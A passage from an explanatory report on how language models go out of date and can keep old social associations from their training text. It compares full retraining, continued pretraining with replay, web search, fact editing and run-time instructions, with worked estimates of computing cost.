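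There is therefore no good evidence that newer social media text is fairer, and on X there are some signs that it is less fair. A better test would be to train separate copies of one model from the same starting point, each on the tweets of a single quarter, and repeat the training with several random seeds. Training five copies for each of Zhou's 11 quarters would take about 7,400 processor-hours, or two and a half times as much computing as training the first TimeLMs model.

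## Keeping a large model current

Language models get worse at predicting text the longer after their knowledge cut-off it was published. Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) measured this in *Mind the Gap* by training pairs of 287-million-parameter models. They trained one model in each pair only on text published up to September 2017, and the other on the same amount of text, including some from 2018 and 2019. They then tested how well both models predicted unseen articles from those two years.

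Their measure, perplexity, is calculated like the pseudo-perplexity of the Twitter models, except that the model predicts each word from only the words before it. A lower score is again better.

| Text | Model with some text from 2018–2019 | Model with text up to September 2017 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, smaller collection | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% |
| News, larger collection | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% |
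| Abstracts of scientific papers | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% |

The gap between models trained with and without recent text widened each month after the cut-off. It grew fastest for names and numbers, and faster for politics and sport than for lifestyle topics. A model with 60% more parameters made better predictions overall but fell behind at the same rate. By the end of 2019, the smaller model trained on recent text outperformed the larger one trained without it.

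The older models were also poor at predicting terms such as "MeToo" and "BlackLivesMatter", which people had begun to discuss differently. Lazaridou and colleagues argue that a model trained before the protests of 2020 could miss newer ways of describing the movement and produce "outdated, biased language". This resembles the value-lock argument, but part of it is supported by measurement. They measured only how well the models predicted text, not what the models wrote about people, and a model can predict a new word poorly without unfairly describing the people who use it. They also warn that an update can teach a model new prejudices.

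### Old text in new crawls

A new crawl of the web still collects old text, because most old pages are still online. Dodge and colleagues estimated when people wrote the pages in C4, a corpus built from an April 2019 crawl, by taking a random million of its web addresses and looking up when the Internet Archive first saved each one. By this measure, 92% of the pages dated from 2011 to 2019, and some were 10 to 20 years old.

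These dates are rough because the archive had records for only about 65% of C4's addresses, and it first recorded some pages many months after their creation, which makes them look too new. An address first recorded in 2008 may hold text that its owner rewrote in 2018, and a page from 2015 may reproduce a speech from 1950. Still, given these figures, it is unlikely that much of C4 predates the web.

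A model can also learn an old version of a source even when its developer has supplied a newer one. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, define a model's "effective cutoff" as the date of the version it predicts best. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and calculated each model's perplexity on every version.

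Models trained on The Pile did best on Wikipedia versions from March 2020, the date of the copy in their training data, so the method gave the right date where it was known. The RedPajama model's training text included a copy from March 2023, but the model did best on versions from 2019. A version of the Falcon model did best on text from around January 2020, even though its corpus excluded Wikipedia's own site. It had learned from copies of Wikipedia articles on other websites.

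Cheng and colleagues searched the training corpora and found two causes. New Common Crawl snapshots contain a considerable amount of old text, and the programs that remove duplicates miss nearly identical pages. Suppose editors slightly change an article every year, and a corpus contains one version from each of the past five years. A program that deletes only exact copies will keep all five, so four of the five versions the model trains on are out of date.

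Old versions of Wikipedia articles can remain in training data after the articles are rewritten. This weakens the usual defence against value-lock, which is that later models learn from the updated text. When editors rewrote articles on police shootings after Black Lives Matter, the old text remained in earlier crawls and on sites that had copied it. A developer could add the new version and still train a model that mostly reproduces the old wording.

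A model's effective cut-off can be earlier than the latest events it has learned about. The cut-off marks the version of a source whose wording the model predicts best, though nearby versions often fit almost as well. A model that best predicts the 2019 version of an article may still answer questions about events in 2022. *LLMLagBench* (2025) looks for the latest events a model has learned about by asking it about dated events. xAI's Grok-4 answered well on events up to late 2024, after which its accuracy fell and it began to refuse. This test finds the date of the newest text, but legacy bias depends more on the text that influenced the model most, which Cheng's test dates for one source at a time.

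### The cost of training and updating

The cost of training depends mainly on the size of the model and the amount of text. For each token, a model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, and the training procedure performs about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter. A model with 8 billion parameters that learns from 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about

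6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 operations

A processor that performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second would take 1.8 billion seconds, or 500,000 hours, to train the model. A thousand such processors would finish in about three weeks. Assuming a round rental price of $3 an hour for each processor, the training would cost $1.5 million.

An update on 5% as many tokens takes 5% as much computation, which is 25,000 processor-hours, or $75,000 at the same price. The thousand processors would need about a day. These figures exclude the trial runs, choosing the text, and the post-training that a developer has to repeat or check after changing the underlying model.

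Developers have other ways to keep a model current that need little or no training. They differ in whether they change the facts a model gives, the associations it has learned, or neither:

| Method | Processor-hours of training in this example | Facts | Associations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 500,000 | Changes them | Changes them if the mix of text changes |
| Continued pretraining on 5% as many tokens | 25,000 | Changes them | Can change them, depending on the mix |
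| Web search | None | Changes them only in answers that use the results | Leaves them in place |
| Editing single facts | Very few | Changes them one at a time | Leaves nearly all in place |
| Instructions at run time | None | Supplies only those in the instruction | Leaves them in place, but may affect the answer |

### Full retraining

To retrain a model fully, a developer starts again from random parameters, trains on a new corpus and repeats the post-training. Only this method can produce a model that was never trained on the old text. In practice, developers typically combine many or all of the past Common Crawl snapshots, which dilutes the old text without removing it. Of the 1,000 invented headlines, 800 were old and 200 recent. Adding another 200 recent ones lowered the share containing "suspect" only from 90% to 87%, while dropping the 800 old ones lowered it to 70%.

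Dropping old text also removes most of what people have written about history, mathematics and many other subjects. A developer could remove only some of it, for instance by keeping old mathematics pages and leaving out old crime reports, but would need reliable dates for the text.

### Continued pretraining

Continued pretraining trains an existing model on newer text. The main difficulty is that the model forgets older material if it is trained only on new material. Developers can counter this by mixing some of the older text back in, which is called "replay".

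Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this approach in *TiC-LM*. They built a corpus from 114 Common Crawl snapshots, dated May 2013 to July 2024, and trained a 3-billion-parameter model on one snapshot at a time. The model started with 110 billion tokens from the May 2013 snapshot and was then updated on each later snapshot, for a total of 440 billion tokens.

In the most practical version, half of the data in each update came from the newest month and the other half came equally from all earlier months. Li and colleagues compared this with training seven models from scratch, one about every two years, on 1.16 trillion tokens in total, which took 2.6 times as much computing.

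The table compares each method's perplexity with that of one model trained from scratch on all the months up to July 2024. Positive figures are worse.

| Method | Pages from earlier months | Pages from the latest month | Pages from later months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates with new text only | +8.5% | −1.1% | +15.6% |
| Updates with half old text* | −0.2% | +1.6% | +16.6% |
| Updates with equal amounts from every month so far | +0.1% | +4.5% | +17.8% |
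| Retraining about every two years | −0.3% | +3.8% | +17.7% |

*Li and colleagues also made the later updates gentler by lowering the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the parameters.

When half the text in each monthly update was old, the updated models did as well as retrained models on older pages and better on current ones, because the retrained models went out of date between versions. Models updated with only new text did best on current pages but lost much of what they had learned earlier. Every method did much worse on pages from later months, as *Mind the Gap* would predict.

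The best mix of old and new pages depended on how quickly the subject changed. Replaying older pages improved predictions of answers on a mathematics forum and of the manual for NumPy, a programming tool from 1995. It worsened predictions for PyTorch, a tool from 2016, and for the programming site Stack Overflow. Most of the older pages predate PyTorch, so replaying them used training time on text that could not help.

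None of these tests measured bias, but replay preserves old ways of writing about crime along with the model's mathematics. Suppose that 90% of the old headlines in an update contain "suspect" and 70% of the new ones do. An update with half of each trains the model towards 80%. If the update instead contains equal amounts from all 114 months, less than 1% of the text is new, and the target stays at almost 90%.

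Li and colleagues suggest filtering the replayed text to keep only what is most useful. They were concerned with knowledge, but a developer could use the same filter to leave out text with known stereotypes. Somebody would have to identify that text, and the filters discussed earlier often removed the wrong pages.

An updated model may also stay biased towards its original training text. Li and colleagues took the May 2013 model and trained it on all the remaining months mixed together. It averaged 49.9% on 22 general tests, compared with 50.6% for the model trained from scratch on all the text. They give a bias towards the 2013 text as one possible reason. The difference is small and the tests measured general ability, so this is only weak evidence that early associations survive long updates.

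Smaller adjustments appear mainly to teach a model new words. Lazaridou and colleagues kept training their older news model on each new article as it arrived. Perplexity on 287 words that had recently become common, such as "Novichok", fell from 110 to 66, while perplexity on all words fell only from 22.45 to 22.17. Adjusting only 198,000 of the model's 287 million parameters worked nearly as well. Such an update might teach a model the name of a movement without much changing how it describes the people in it. Tests on quarterly Twitter models found little change in bias scores, though those models were small and the scores noisy.

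### Web search

A product with web search turns the user's question into a query, retrieves some pages and adds their text to the model's input. The parameters stay the same, but the model can copy from the new text. Lazaridou's older model had a perplexity of 695 on the new words when they first appeared in an article. On their second appearance, its perplexity was 76 if the first mention was still in the model's context and more than 2,700 if it was not.

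The same study tested models on questions about news articles from 2009, with the article supplied. A model trained on text up to the end of 2008 and one trained on text up to the end of 2009 both had an F1 score of 0.47. Without an article, models with older training text were less accurate on questions about who held a government post in 2019.

Search therefore works well for something like the kidney formula, where one current page contains the correction. The product must still search at the right moment and find the right page, which may be why search brought GPT-5 such uneven gains on medical guidelines. Search is poorly suited to covert bias because, when an employer asks a model to compare two cover letters, no recent web page could answer the question, so the model will judge the applicants with the associations it already has.

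### Editing facts and giving instructions

Developers can use an editing method to change a single statement, such as a model's answer to "Does the standard US kidney formula include race?" They try to find a small change to the parameters that makes the new answer likely without affecting answers to unrelated questions. This takes very little computing. Lazaridou and colleagues name editing as a possible remedy for outdated models, along with storing facts in an external memory that developers can update separately.

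A model that answers the edited question correctly may still fail to apply the new fact. It might say that the formula no longer includes race and still give a higher estimate for a Black patient, so a developer would need to test both the statement and the estimate. Associations are even harder to edit this way because no single statement expresses them. For instance, no sentence in the headline example says that Black men are suspects. The activation edits that removed racial gaps from hiring decisions acted on a general direction inside the model, and even those edits left its training unchanged.

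Developers can also write instructions that the model reads before every conversation. These can give today's date, state that the 2021 kidney formula has replaced the 2009 one, or forbid the use of race in a decision. They require almost no work and take effect immediately. Like search results, they add text to the input without changing what the model has learned. Researchers who tried using instructions to reduce dialect bias got inconsistent results, and an instruction cannot correct a problem its writer does not know about.

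### Whether retraining is still too expensive

In 2021, Bender and colleagues judged that even large corporations could not afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up with social change, but the largest developers now can.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). At the speed and price assumed above, 10^26 operations take 69 million processor-hours and cost about $210 million. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Training a model with 10^26 operations from scratch every quarter would therefore take about 2% of that spending.

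The 10^26 figure includes post-training, according to a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A reply points out that McCandlish said "most" models, so the largest may have used more. But even five times as much computing would cost about a tenth of a quarter's spending. The real share would be higher, because developers also run many experiments before the final training run. Quarterly retraining would still be affordable, though these figures don't show that it would be sensible.

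Training also becomes more efficient. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, C, and related it to the number of training operations, F:

C = k ln F + b

Here k measures how much capability increases with extra computing, and b rises as developers find better methods. If b rises by 0.297 in a year and k is 0.168, a developer can reach the same capability with about one-sixth of the computing, because e^(0.297/0.168) is about six. Retraining the 8-billion-parameter model to the same standard a year later would take about 83,000 processor-hours and cost $250,000.

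The estimate is very uncertain because k comes from only three families of four Llama models each. The plausible range runs from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement. The calculation also does not separate better algorithms from better training data. Part of the gain may come from stricter filtering, which can make a corpus less representative, as FineWeb-Edu's very low share of African American English suggests.

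Cost remains a barrier for universities, charities and small companies. Few of them can spend $1.5 million on a mid-sized model, and many build on older models that others have released. Detectors based on BERT are an example, and nobody is obliged to replace them when a better model appears. The value-lock argument's concern about old models staying in use therefore applies more to these users than to the companies Bender's team had in mind.

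### New releases without new pretraining

A developer that can afford to retrain a model may still choose not to. Post-training can make a model much more capable without new pretraining, so a new version number is weak evidence that the pretraining text is recent.

Two releases with nearly the same pretraining loss, the penalty for wrong predictions, may share the same pretrained model. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss measures the model after pretraining and does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. OpenAI and Anthropic recently published the loss for their models.

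Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, and concludes that nearly all the progress in between came from post-training.

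Equal losses do not prove that a developer reused a model, because two models trained separately on text from different years could reach the same loss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI measured its losses on a sample of its own code. Newer text about people could change a model's associations considerably without changing how well it predicts code.

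Pretraining has since become more active, at least at OpenAI. Cotra and Denain calculate that the logarithm of perplexity on this code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The sample is small, and thezvi reports a concern that the acceleration is a measurement artefact. If the acceleration is real, OpenAI has probably pretrained several new models in 2026. Pretraining more often gives OpenAI more opportunities to change the training text, but larger models or better algorithms could produce the same improvement with an old corpus.

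A model's cut-off date is a better guide to the age of its training text than its release date, though it gives the age of only the newest text. xAI released Grok-4 in July 2025, so if the estimated cut-off of late 2024 is right, even its newest text was more than half a year old at launch.

### Access to fresh text

Updating a model requires access to recent text as well as money and computing power. Reddit and X have charged for large-scale access to their posts since 2023, which favours companies that can pay. Websites can also ask crawlers to stay away, usually in a file called robots.txt, or demand that an archive delete their pages. Cheng and colleagues report that Common Crawl removed *New York Times* articles from recent snapshots because of copyright concerns and stopped collecting them. Developers who rely on free crawls can therefore end up with a publisher's old articles, from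 earlier snapshots, but no new ones.

In the corpus that Li and colleagues built, the share of text from Wikipedia and from a set of news sites dropped sharply in 2017. A newer crawl therefore has different authors as well as more recent text.

Changing a model's training sources can affect its associations even if every page is new. Dodge and colleagues asked UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, to choose between people of different ethnicities in questions that gave no basis for a choice, such as which of two women was a bad driver. The model tended to favour Jewish people and disfavour Arab people. The pattern was similar in C4, where 73.2% of the positive and negative words in paragraphs that mentioned "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab".

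That gap of 7.5 percentage points shrank to 4.5 in articles from *The New York Times* and disappeared in those from Al Jazeera. If publishers with small gaps block crawlers and others do not, newer crawls could contain more of this bias than older ones. Dodge and colleagues did not retrain the model without particular sites, so the match between the text and the model does not prove that one caused the other.

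Machine-written pages make dates even less reliable. Google Patents, which supplied more text to C4 than any other website, uses machine translation to put foreign patents into English. These translations may make up to just over a tenth of the patents in C4. Some began as paper documents, and scanning introduced spelling errors and dropped words before the text was translated. A patent written in Japanese decades ago can therefore enter a corpus as a recent English page.

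Dodge and colleagues expected the share of machine-written text to grow as language models spread, and chatbots can now write whole websites. These pages have current dates but may contain the associations of the model that wrote them. Suppose 200 headlines are added to the original 1,000, of which 90% use "suspect". Editors write half of the new headlines and use the word 70% of the time, while a model trained on the original 1,000 writes the other half and uses it 90% of the time. The overall share falls from 90% to 88%, rather than to the 87% it would reach if editors wrote all 200. If the model writes all 200, the share stays at 90%, and retraining on the enlarged corpus does not change how often the model uses the word.
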